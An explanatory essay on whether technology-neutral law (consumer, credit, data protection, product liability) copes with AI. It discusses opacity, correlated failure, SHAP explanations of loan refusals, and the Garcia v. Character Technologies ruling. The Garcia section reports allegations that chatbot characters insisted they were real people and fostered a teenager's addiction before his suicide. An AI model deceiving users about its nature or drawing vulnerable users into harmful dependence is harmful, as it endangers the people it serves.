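# Where technology-neutral risk rules break down for AI systems

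## What a technology-neutral rule is and what it assumes

A technology-neutral rule applies in the same way whatever technology people use. A ban on deceiving customers, for example, covers a lie in a newspaper advertisement or on a website and a false claim from a shop's chatbot, and legislatures don't have to amend it when a new medium appears. An AI-specific rule, by contrast, applies only because a system counts as artificial intelligence.

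Governments worried about harm from AI have had to decide how far they can rely on existing technology-neutral rules. These include consumer protection, product safety and discrimination law, banking supervision, and the general duty to compensate people one carelessly injures. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules with kettles, cars and bank clerks in mind. Whether they work as well for software that keeps changing after sale, or that thousands of firms run at once, depends on usually unstated assumptions.

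### Three meanings of neutrality

In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) found that people who called for neutral regulation of information technology meant different things by "neutral", and asked whether neutrality was as desirable as "motherhood and apple pie". Three senses of the word cause most of the problems.

In one sense, a rule is technology-neutral if it does not name a technology. The US Copyright Act, which covers works fixed "by any method now known or later developed", is about as open as a statute can be. The Pen Register Act, an American surveillance law, once applied only to devices that recorded the numbers dialled on a telephone line. In 2001 Congress rewrote it to cover all "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information". The law professor Paul Ohm gives both examples in the Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy,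 and Technology* (2010) and adds that most statutes fall between the extremes.

In another sense, a rule is technology-neutral if it is outcome-based, meaning that it sets a result to reach or avoid and lets the regulated party choose the method. *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (Maxwell and Bourreau, 2015) illustrates this with radio interference. A regulator can cap the interference an operator causes, which is a performance standard, or tell the operator which transmission system to install, which is a design standard.

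In the context of competition, neutrality means treating rival technologies alike. Maxwell and Bourreau describe two versions. In one, regulators should apply the same principles to every technology. In the other, they should not push the market toward a technology they have chosen in advance.

A rule can have one of these features and lack the others, as European telecommunications law did. Until 2002, telephone, cable and mobile networks each had their own rules. The EU's Framework Directive of that year replaced them with a single test for all networks: define the market, find any dominant firm, and impose a remedy. The test named no technology, but its effects differed between rival technologies. Regulators could order the owner of a copper telephone network to open its lines to competitors, while owners of other kinds of network did not have that duty. The remedy was also not outcome-based,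 because an owner who had to share its lines could not offer to achieve the same level of competition in another way.

A rule can also be outcome-based without being technology-neutral. A rule that chatbots must not give dangerous medical advice, for example, would name the technology but let the maker decide how to comply. Still, the rules that governments most often stretch to cover AI tend to be both outcome-based and technology-neutral.

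### From telephone networks to AI

In telecoms the principle mainly guarded against governments choosing the wrong technology. European authorities had imposed one mobile standard, GSM, in the 1990s. In 2009 EU lawmakers instead required spectrum licences to be neutral, except in limited cases. In theory, a firm with an old GSM licence could then run a 4G network on it, though it had to ask the regulator, who first checked the effect on competition. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) read the principle as a limit on the state, which should let the market decide which technologies succeed. They also argued that judging whether a policy is neutral requires an economic analysis of its effects, not just a reading of its text.

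From there the principle spread to internet policy, data protection and eventually AI. The European Commission said the definition of AI in its 2021 proposal for an AI Act was as technology neutral as possible, though people dispute whether a law about AI can be neutral at all.

The argument for technology neutrality changed as it moved from telecoms, where it was about which network wins, to AI risk, where it is about who gets hurt and who is responsible. The reasons for letting the market choose between copper and fibre do not show that injury law suits a product that rewrites itself. Reed's list of the aims behind neutrality, which Ohm quotes, also mixes different concerns: making law last, treating online and offline conduct equally, and encouraging people to take up the technology. Only the first two have much to do with controlling risk.

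Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, offers the most useful defence of neutrality from this period, though a qualified one. Koops treats neutrality as a trade-off between law that lasts and law that people can predict. Abstract wording still applies when technology changes, but it leaves firms unsure what they must do now. For Koops, the right level of abstraction depends on the goal of the rule, how turbulent the technology is, how urgently people need certainty and how much room courts have to interpret. Koops suggests combining general statutes with more concrete rules beneath them, and checking periodically whether the whole still works.

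Ohm argued against the principle in a Texas Law Review article, where he took each of the usual arguments for technology-neutral surveillance law and used it to argue against neutrality.

Consistency is the most common of them, and the standard example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which treated messages carried by wire differently from messages carried by radio. By the 2000s, American intelligence agencies faced serious legal hurdles if a foreigner's call travelled through a fibre-optic cable, and almost none if it went by satellite. Officials told Congress that overseas calls had moved from satellites to cables since 1978 and that the distinction had become an accident of engineering. Congress removed it for foreign targets, first temporarily in 2007 and then in 2008. It looks like a clear example of a technology-specific rule ageing badly.

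But critics disputed the history. David Kris, later the Justice Department's head of national security, wrote that both cables and satellites carried large quantities of overseas traffic in 1978. If so, Congress may have drawn the line on purpose. Ohm does not settle who was right. He objects that legislators who treat neutrality as a principle stop asking whether two technologies differ. For him, the only sound principle is to treat similar technologies alike and different ones differently.

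Keeping up with change also has drawbacks. A 1994 statute required American telecoms carriers to build networks that police could tap, and Congress had spent almost all its hearings on digital telephone switches. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission applied the statute's neutral wording to broadband and internet calling, about which Congress had heard very little evidence. Libraries and universities objected, but a federal court let the decision stand. Ohm adds that broad wording leaves future decisions to the executive, the branch that surveillance law is supposed to restrain.

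Ohm's point about the executive mostly doesn't apply to AI, because a judge who applies product law to a chatbot doesn't gain power the way a spy agency does from vague surveillance law. His worries about missed differences and missing evidence apply well, since a legislature that passed a product safety law decades ago never considered a product that learns. But Ohm still needs neutral rules. Technology-specific laws expire when people switch tools, and he counts on a neutral background rule, the constitutional limit on unreasonable searches, to fill the gap until Congress acts.

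### The case for neutral rules on AI

The simplest argument for technology-neutral rules is that they last. Dickinson (2026) makes this argument in *Law Proofing the Future*, starting from a cycle that has repeated from the printing press through comic books to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. Dickinson argues that the resulting statutes do badly for reasons that have little to do with the invention. Legislators must guess where the technology is going. Large companies have the most at stake and the best lobbyists, so they shape the rules meant to constrain them. Agencies then find rulemaking so slow and legally risky that they stop updating what they wrote. In Dickinson's view, general law on injury, contract and fraud avoids most of these problems because harm and fraud remain the same wrongs when the technology changes, and judges can adapt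 the law case by case.

The argument that agencies are slow is strong, and it gets stronger the faster the technology moves. The premise that AI's core problems are not so different from those the law has long handled is weaker. It may be right, but history cannot establish it, because the printing press could not revise itself quickly, as an AI system might. Judges refine the law through lawsuits, so the method also needs a steady supply of cases in which someone has been hurt, there is someone to sue, and a court can work out what happened.

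A neutral rule is also hard to avoid. An AI-specific rule needs a definition of AI, and some systems will only just meet any definition. A firm with such a system could replace its trained model with a long list of hand-written instructions and no longer be covered, while treating its customers much as before. A rule about how the firm treats its customers would apply to both systems, so it gives the firm no reason to switch.

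The most often overlooked argument for technology-neutral rules is that the alternative to AI can be worse. Suppose a warehouse can prevent forklift accidents with either a camera system that learns or a tired employee who blows a whistle. If the law requires an expensive assessment only for the camera, some warehouses will choose the employee, even where the camera would have prevented more injuries. A rule that holds the owner to the same duty of safety either way doesn't favor one option over the other.

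Australia applied these arguments to the Australian Consumer Law, which bans misleading conduct, guarantees minimum standards for goods and services, and makes manufacturers liable for goods with safety defects. In an October 2024 discussion paper, the Australian Treasury (2024) described the law's requirements as "technology-neutral" and asked whether they still suited products with AI in them. A year later, the Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) found that the law was "generally well adapted" to the risks and that AI gave no reason to change the regulator's powers. It also found that consumers had protection similar to that in the EU, the UK and Singapore, and in some cases better.

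The Treasury did find places where the wording creaked:

- It is unclear whether some software counts as a good or a service, so the Treasury suggested amending the list of things that the law expressly treats as goods.
- Several firms may have a hand in one AI product, and a clearer definition of "manufacturer" would help to show which of them owes what.
- Manufacturers' defences may need technical changes for software-enabled goods over which the maker keeps some control after supply.

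These repairs would keep the law technology-neutral. The Australian Treasury's statement *Review confirms consumer law protects Australians in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) described them as "a handful of minor changes" and promised to consult the states and territories.

The review's endorsement of the existing framework is real but limited. The review drew on two roundtables and on written submissions, which the Treasury accepted for four weeks, and it did not cover consumer rules for financial products. Most respondents liked the existing framework, but a few worried about psychological harm, AI that misleads people, and whether regulators could get an unsafe product off the market. The Treasury also listed characteristics of AI that might raise the risk to consumers: it adapts, it can act without human intervention, and its outputs are hard to explain. The list does not include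 the possibility that one fault affects many users at once, or that harm occurs faster than anyone can respond.

### What outcome-based rules take for granted

Even supporters of outcome-based rules accept that they have limits. Maxwell and Bourreau note that performance standards can be a poor choice where a regulator struggles to verify compliance and the danger is great, as with nuclear power stations. Telling the operator to avoid a meltdown and checking afterwards would give the public little protection.

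In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell gave a more general account of when it is safe to wait for the outcome. He compared two ways of controlling accidents: liability, which lets people act as they like but makes them pay for the harm they cause, and safety regulation, in which an authority sets requirements in advance. Which works better depends on four factors: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm in full, whether the party might never face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

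A firm has less incentive to be careful if it might not be sued or couldn't pay for all the harm it causes. If its product has a 1% chance each year of causing 100 million dollars of harm, the expected harm is 1 million dollars a year, so a precaution that removes the risk for 300,000 dollars is well worth taking. But if the firm has only 20 million dollars and there is a 50% chance that nobody sues it, its expected payment is 0.01 × 0.5 × 20 million, or 100,000 dollars a year, and it saves money by skipping the precaution. More generally, expected harm is *p* × *H*, the chance of an accident times its size. The firm's expected payment is *p* × *q* × the smaller of *H* and *A*, where *q* is the chance of a successful claim and *A* is what the firm can pay. The expected payment is less than the expected harm whenever *q* is below one or *A* is below *H*.

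Regulation has its own weakness, because the regulator never knows enough to set the requirement exactly right. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. Either tool can be technology-neutral or specific to one technology. A legislature can require advance approval for any dangerous product, whatever technology it uses, or write a liability rule for AI alone. Shavell's framework helps show what a rule relies on when it applies only after harm has occurred.

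A technology-neutral rule first assumes that **someone can trace the harm to a responsible party**. If no one can, the injured person may never sue, which is Shavell's concern. AI threatens this assumption through *opacity*, the difficulty of finding out why a system produced a given output. An engineer can read an ordinary program line by line, but a trained model's behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. The firm that trained the model also may not be the one that built the product or the one that used it. Strict liability removes part of the burden by making a producer pay for harm from a defective product without proof that anyone was careless. The injured person still has to show that a defect existed and that it caused the injury.

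The rule also assumes that **this party can pay**. That may not hold for AI systems because of *correlated failure*, where failures in many deployments share a cause and so tend to happen together. One careless driver causes one crash, but many companies may build their products on the same general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks), and a fault in that model can reach all their customers in the same week. A firm that could easily pay one claim may go bankrupt if it faces ten thousand.

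In practice, outcome-based rules also need two assumptions that Shavell does not list. One is that **the thing being judged stays the same**. A court that asks whether a kettle was safe when it left the factory can examine the kettle, or another from the same batch. An *adaptive system* is one whose behaviour changes after release because it learns, is updated or operates in changing surroundings. The version that a regulator tested in March may no longer exist by the time the system hurts someone in June, and it may be hard to say which version the maker should answer for.

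The other assumption is that **there is time to detect a problem and correct it**. Complaints build up, somebody investigates, and the maker recalls the product. This limits the damage only if it builds up slowly enough. *Speed* undermines the assumption, because a system can act so fast, or on such a scale, that most of the harm is done before a person notices. A later penalty may still teach the next firm to take care, but it doesn't contain the first accident, which matters a great deal if that accident is large or irreversible.

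None of the four properties is unique to AI. Ordinary software changes after sale, a contaminated ingredient can spoil many medicines at once, and doctors prescribed many drugs long before anyone knew why they worked. The Australian review similarly observed that some of the complaints it received were about software in general. Rules could therefore target the properties themselves, an option that the debate between neutral and AI-specific rules tends to overlook. A property-based rule applies to any technology that has a given property, such as speed or change after sale. For example, a duty to re-test any product after a major update would cover both a car's braking software and a chatbot.

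Whether a property really defeats a neutral rule, or only makes it awkward to apply, is hard to tell in the abstract. Particular cases can show it, and they need the same questions each time:

1. What did the neutral rule require, and from whom?
2. Which of the four properties, if any, put it under strain?
3. What happened as a result?
4. Did the authorities leave the rule alone, reinterpret it, amend it, or write a new one for AI?

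A rule that nobody has amended may be working well, or it may be that no victim has yet managed to bring a claim under it. Similarly, a new AI law may show that the old rule had failed, or only that legislators wanted to be seen to act. In each case, it helps to ask whether ordinary software or a careless person would have caused the same problem for the rule.

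## Explaining a loan refusal made by a model

Opaque models ought to cause the most trouble for rules that require reasons, and American credit law has had such a rule since 1976. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons in writing or tell the applicant how to get them. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. Congress wanted to discourage discrimination, reasoning that lenders who must explain their decisions have less room for prejudice, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their credit.

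Regulation B, which implements the Act, gives the lender 30 days from a complete application to notify the applicant and requires it to give the "principal" reasons for a refusal. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency in charge of the regulation, publishes official comments on it. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", even if those factors seem odd. For example, a lender must tell an applicant if the scoring system marked them down for the age of their car.

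In other ways the comments require surprisingly little. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying whether the residence was too short. The bureau also thinks that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

### The circulars and what remains of them

These rules don't mention any technology, and they apply whether a loan is refused by a loan officer with a paper file or by a computer. Some lenders had begun to use machine learning models, which use past data to find combinations of facts that predict default. This raised the question of whether a lender could refuse someone without giving reasons if it didn't know why its model had turned them down.

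The bureau said in a circular of May 2022, printed in the Federal Register (2022), that the duty to give reasons applies "regardless of the technology used". A lender may not use a model that leaves it unable to give accurate reasons, and cannot use its failure to understand the model as a defence. In a footnote, the bureau added that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it. Lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for some models.

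A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), first released in September 2023, dealt with vague reasons. Many lenders tick reasons on a sample form, and the circular warned them not to tick the closest one if it was wrong. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an adequate explanation. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" is probably too broad, and the lender should name something like the type of shop or goods.

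The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with 65 other documents, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* page still lists them as withdrawn. Its acting director gave three reasons in the notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The bureau now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on firms. It was also reducing enforcement, so it needed less guidance. And firms had no strong claim to rely on documents that were not binding. The notice mentions two documents whose legal reasoning the bureau thought wrong, but neither circular is among them. It also describes the withdrawals as "not necessarily final".

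The Act, Regulation B and the official comments remain in force. The circulars had never imposed duties of their own, and they took most of their argument from the comments. Lenders no longer have an explicit statement that complex models get no exemption, but the underlying rules still give them none. A lawyer at the National Consumer Law Center said "The law is still the law", and applicants can still sue. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the duty to give reasons is not among the principal changes listed by the law firm Orrick. Its *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three, which concern discrimination claims, discouraging people from applying, and special lending programmes.

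Enforcement is the weaker point, because the bureau said in 2025 that it would not prioritise action against firms that departed from the withdrawn guidance. Other agencies and the states can still act. But according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the advocacy group Better Markets complained that one of those agencies, the federal regulator of national banks, had ignored unfair lending in its AI framework.

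Colorado has also written an AI-specific rule. From January 1, 2027, banks there must disclose that they used AI in a decision, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and let them correct errors, according to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's detailed rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection. A list of all the data helps customers spot mistakes, but it doesn't tell them which item led to the refusal.

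### How a lender gets reasons out of a model

Even with an older credit scorecard, a lender explaining a refusal has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. The scorecard awards points for each factor, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark, so the lender can see where the applicant lost points. The CFPB accepts an explanation that names the factors where the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants.

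These can give different results. Suppose the pass mark is 120 and an applicant scores 96:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 42 | 50 | 8 | 68 | 26 |
| Debt relative to income | 40 | 42 | 2 | 45 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 14 | 30 | 16 | 32 | 18 |
| Total | 96 | 122 | 26 | 145 | 49 |

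The applicant's main problem is a short credit history if the lender compares them with people who just passed, but a poor payment record if it compares them with everyone. The lender may use either comparison, and the scorecard and the refusal are the same in both cases, but the applicant could conclude from the first reason that they should wait a few years and from the second that they should pay bills on time. A lender using three factors could list them all, but with thirty, the choice of comparison can determine which four the applicant sees.

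Everything in this example is transparent, and the scorecard is short enough to fit on an index card. Choosing a baseline was already a problem before machine learning.

A machine learning model adds a further difficulty, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others and there is no column of points to read. Lenders can instead treat the model as a sealed box and test it. A popular family of methods, known as SHAP, borrows an idea from game theory, the *Shapley value*, which divides a joint result among the people who produced it. The procedure goes roughly like this:

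1. Choose a reference applicant, such as someone who passed, and run the model on their details.
2. Replace the reference applicant's details with the refused applicant's, one factor at a time, and note how much the score moves at each step.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of replacement, and average each factor's effect.

Suppose the reference applicant scores 130 and the pass mark is again 120. A short credit history alone lowers the score to 120, and high card balances alone lower it to 110. The refused applicant has both, and the combination lowers the score much further, to 70. If we change the history first, it accounts for 10 points and the balances for 50. If we change the balances first, they account for 20 points and the history for 40. The averages are 25 points for history and 35 for balances, so high balances become the main reason.

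If *f* is the model's score, *x* the refused applicant and *r* the reference, the contributions always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r*), here −60. The reference can also be an average. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of European data protection law, presented experts with a credit refusal in which the average score for "good credit" was 0.7 and the applicant's was 0.32. Together, the factors had to account for the fall of 0.38.

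The fact that the shares add up may be too reassuring. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that it proves only that the method has shared out the whole gap, not that the lender picked a suitable reference. The paper also treats related facts as a block, which isn't specific enough for a notice, because a bad result for the credit card block doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

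The number of model runs is also a practical problem. Six blocks require 64 runs for each reference applicant, one for every combination of old and new values. Thirty separate factors would require more than a billion, so software often estimates the answer from a sample.

### Disagreement between explanations

Earlier work found that different explanation methods can disagree substantially about the same model and the same person. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) examines disagreement within one method. In its main example, a model confidently refuses a loan to an applicant from the public German Credit dataset, and repeated runs of the same explanation procedure rank different factors highest. Some of the variation comes from retraining the model and some from the explanation method itself, in proportions that depend on the data. According to the paper, the sizes of the contributions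 can also look stable overall while the top-ranked factors change. This kind of instability matters most to an applicant because a refusal notice lists only the top-ranked factors.

Small choices about how data is represented can also change an explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a hypothetical loan applicant aged 30. If an analyst replaces the exact age with the band "under 50" when producing the explanation, age appears less important, although the model and its decision haven't changed. The paper finds the same effect for a person in a real income dataset. A lender could use this to avoid mentioning age when explaining a refusal.

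Experiments on public datasets show that a lender can follow a respectable procedure twice for the same refusal and get a different main reason the second time. They don't show how often real refusal notices would change, since that depends on the model, the data and the method. They are also a poor guide to what a particular bank sends out.

Could the lender check which explanation is right, as the 2022 footnote expected? Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, examined the available tests of whether an explanation is *faithful*, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model behaved. They proved that three standard tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of the tests are easy to describe:

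- **Sufficiency:** keep only the factors that the explanation names, and see whether the model still reaches the same result.
- **Comprehensiveness:** remove those factors, and see whether the result weakens.

A loan applicant may have a recent bankruptcy and no income, either of which would be enough for the model to refuse. An explanation that names only the bankruptcy does well on sufficiency, because the bankruptcy alone produces the refusal, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the model would still refuse without it. Whether the bankruptcy is "the reason" depends on what one means by a reason, which is at least as much a legal and philosophical question as a statistical one.

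Shanklin and colleagues studied a US bank's proposed method, which picks the set of reasons with the largest average contribution. They argued that the form and purpose of a refusal notice justify some of the method's choices and leave others open. That seems right, and it means a regulator could settle some of the open questions by rule.

### The European ruling on credit scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. In the leading case on what this means, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing ten euros a month after the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her a bad risk.

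CK asked how the firm had reached its result. The firm told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that showed very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. The firm added nothing, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the firm had already done enough. CK sued again. The next court saw clear signs that the firm's information was false, since the actual profiling had rated her as unable to afford ten euros a month. It asked the EU's top court what the firm had to tell her.

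In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Firms must provide this even when the procedure is complex, and they can't just hand over a formula, because the explanation must be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If a firm claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

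Under the Court's suggestion, an applicant would learn more than from an American notice. For the applicant with a short history and high balances, the US notice could list both factors, with balances first. A European explanation could add that paying off the balances would have raised the score from 70 to 120, enough to pass, while a longer history alone would have raised it only to 110. Somebody would still have to choose which changes to mention, since different changes may reverse the same refusal. But the applicant would get a claim about the model that an expert could test.

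The ruling also provides someone to do the checking, but the remedy is slow. More than five years passed between the first Austrian decision and the judgment in Luxembourg, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

The GDPR right is also less technology-neutral than the American duty because it covers decisions based solely on automated processing. It is closer to a property-based rule, since automation triggers it whether the software is a simple scorecard or a neural network. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) notes that since November 20, 2026, an EU consumer credit directive has widened the trigger, letting borrowers ask for an explanation whenever their assessment involves automated processing.

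### How far the duty holds

The American duty to explain a refusal deals with opacity better than most technology-neutral rules can. Someone with an ordinary injury claim has to find out what went wrong and prove it, whereas a lender must explain its decision to a refused borrower before any lawsuit. A lender that can't do so may not use the model. The burden of an opaque model therefore falls on the lender that chose it, which gives the lender a reason to buy or build one that is easier to explain.

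The duty does much less to guarantee that the stated reason is the true one. A lender chooses the comparison group, the explanation method and how to group the data. Each choice may be defensible, but the applicant sees only the result. An applicant given the reason "payment record" can check whether the record is correct, but not whether it caused the refusal. Lenders also have some incentive to pick reasons that are hard to contest, a risk that Shanklin and colleagues note from earlier work.

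Human loan officers may be no better at giving accurate reasons for a refusal. Regulation B requires their reasons to match what they actually reviewed in the file, but nobody can observe an officer's reasoning directly. An officer who disliked an applicant's accent can write "insufficient income" and may even believe it. A model is easier to check in one respect, because an auditor can change a single fact and run it again, thousands of times if necessary, but can't rerun an officer's past decision.

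This reply is largely correct, and it weakens the claim that AI made the rule stop working. Stated reasons were always an imperfect guide to real ones. A loan officer's bad habit distorts only the notices that officer writes, while a lender's choice of comparison group affects every notice it sends. But that also makes the fault easier to fix. Without having to define AI, a regulator could prescribe the comparison group, or require lenders to keep old versions of their models so that examiners can rerun a sample of refusals.

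## Lawsuits over harm from chatbots in the United States

Unlike a borrower who is refused credit, a person who blames a chatbot for an injury has no right to reasons before suing. They must rely on liability law that American judges developed for products such as cars and water heaters. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let one of the first of these cases proceed without any new statute, so a claim over a chatbot can get past at least the first stage of a lawsuit under existing law. It is less clear whether such a claim can reach a verdict, because that case settled.

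### What a plaintiff must prove

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and the details vary by state. In general, the plaintiff must show that the defendant supplied a product, that the product had a defect, that the defect caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

Chatbots are hard to classify as products because they mostly produce words. Florida follows a section of the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, that doesn't define "product" but gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples. Courts generally don't count ideas or words as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) cited an earlier case in which judges declined to impose strict liability for the words and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons books.

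A product can be defective because of an error in making one unit, a flaw in the design all units share, or missing warnings. Manufacturing defects, such as a crack in a single bottle, fit chatbots badly because many users talk to the same model. A reply that breaks the developer's own policy is arguably a manufacturing defect, but the main lawsuits challenge the design and the warnings.

Causation is hard to prove because the user decides how to act on the chatbot's words, and a defendant can argue that illness or family trouble was the real cause. In Florida, a defendant who owed no legal duty is not liable for another person's suicide. Damage is easy to prove in a case about a death, but much harder in one about a year lost to an obsession.

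Plaintiffs usually add a claim for negligence, which requires proof that the company was careless but doesn't depend on the word "product".

The opacity of AI models matters less in these lawsuits than one might expect. The family often has the conversation or can get it from the company, and under strict liability the plaintiff doesn't have to show why the model produced a sentence. A jury can find that an app lacked a safety feature without anyone explaining the model's inner workings. Opacity becomes a problem again when the plaintiff has to describe what the company should have built instead.

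### The safer alternative design

Under the Restatement's 1998 version, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving out that alternative made the product not reasonably safe.

Not every state requires plaintiffs to show an alternative design. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and kept the older test of whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. California allows either approach. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a California plaintiff who shows that the design caused the injury can require the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This helps plaintiffs a great deal when only the manufacturer understands the product. Even where the law doesn't require an alternative design, a jury will probably want to hear about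 one.

An engineer can design a stronger bracket for a car, but a language model has no equivalent part to redesign, because none of its billions of parameters makes it too agreeable on its own. The plaintiff can instead propose changes around the model, such as an age check, an alert to parents, or a filter that ends a conversation about self-harm. These changes are easy to describe and test. It is much harder to prove that the company should have trained the model differently, because someone would have to train that other model, or find an earlier version or a competitor's product that behaves better and is about as useful.

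Even a simple filter raises false alarms that a court must weigh. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a week, and in 0.1% of them, or 10,000, the user is in real danger. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag 9,000 dangerous conversations and 99,900 harmless ones, or about eleven false alarms for every real one. If a false alarm means that a novelist sees a helpline number, the filter is plainly worth having. If it locks the user out of the account or sends the police, the filter's value is less clear. So the plaintiff has to specify both the filter and what happens when it flags a conversation.

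The plaintiff must then show that the failure to use the alternative caused this particular injury. An expert can feed the opening of the real conversation to a safer system a thousand times and count the dangerous replies, which is a better experiment than most accident cases allow. But after the first different reply, the user would have written something different too, and no experiment can show what that would have been.

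Frequent updates can also give plaintiffs evidence. In November 2025, Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended chats. A plaintiff would naturally cite a change like that as proof that a safer design had been available all along. Federal courts generally don't admit a later safety measure as proof of a defect, though a plaintiff may use it to show that the measure was feasible if the company denies this. California's courts are more willing to admit such evidence in strict liability cases. These rules could matter a lot for a product that changes every few weeks.

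### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of its characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app, withdrawn from ordinary life and believed that the characters were real.

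The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true and decide whether they would support a legal claim. The May 2025 ruling therefore contains no finding about what the chatbot did to him.

In deciding whether the app was a product, the court separated the app's design from the ideas and expressions inside it. Garcia had complained about content, namely sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She had also complained about the design, alleging that the app didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and didn't let users exclude indecent material. The court held that Character.AI was a product as far as her claims arose from these design defects. It reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. A Florida trial court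 had earlier taken a similar view of Lyft's app for drivers, after a crash that the plaintiff blamed on a distracting design.

The distinction between design and content works well for age checks. It works less well for human mannerisms, which a chatbot expresses in words. For example, the characters typed "Uhm" and insisted that they were real people. A model's general tendency to agree with its users is also a design choice that appears only as text. If lawyers can redescribe most content as design, the court's limit will have little effect.

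The company's main defence was that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output because users have a right to receive it. It compared the characters with those in video games, which the US Supreme Court has protected. The court agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. But it found that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", and it was not prepared to hold that they were "at this stage". It relied partly on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform hands its moderation to an AI tool.

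That decision postpones the question of whether chatbot output is speech, and defendants in other courts can argue the point again with better analogies. People write the training material, choose the character and type the prompts, so the output probably involves someone's expression. If a higher court rules that the output is speech, a claim about a missing age check should survive more easily than a claim about the chatbot's tone.

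The other rulings show how ordinary the rest of the analysis was:

- **Duty.** The company had no custody of Sewell, so it did not owe the special duty that a hospital owes a patient. Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a foreseeable risk and can control it, and the court found the allegations sufficient for that.
- **Warnings.** A parent who ignores a warning, or already knows the danger, can't blame a missing label. But Garcia did not have to allege that she had a habit of reading them. She had said that she would have kept her son off the app.
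- **Deception.** The court let her claim under Florida's consumer protection act proceed, on the basis that the app's human-like design had misled her son.
- **Emotional distress.** Her separate claim for intentionally inflicted distress failed, partly because the alleged conduct was directed at her son and not at her.

Google said it had neither made nor distributed the app. The court still found the complaint sufficient for an aiding and abetting claim because it alleged that Google had supplied computing services tailored to the startup's needs.

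Garcia's case never reached a jury. A filing of January 7, 2026, showed that she had settled with Character.AI, its founders and Google. ABC 17 News reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not available. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No appeals court had reviewed the distinction between design and content before the settlement, so other judges are free to reject that distinction.

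*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a sceptical commentary on the ruling published on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins of this kind may offer "false hope", but also that plaintiffs' lawyers could overrun the AI industry. The settlement is consistent with either outcome, because companies settle weak cases to avoid bad publicity as well as strong ones to avoid a verdict.

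### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the user's own choices

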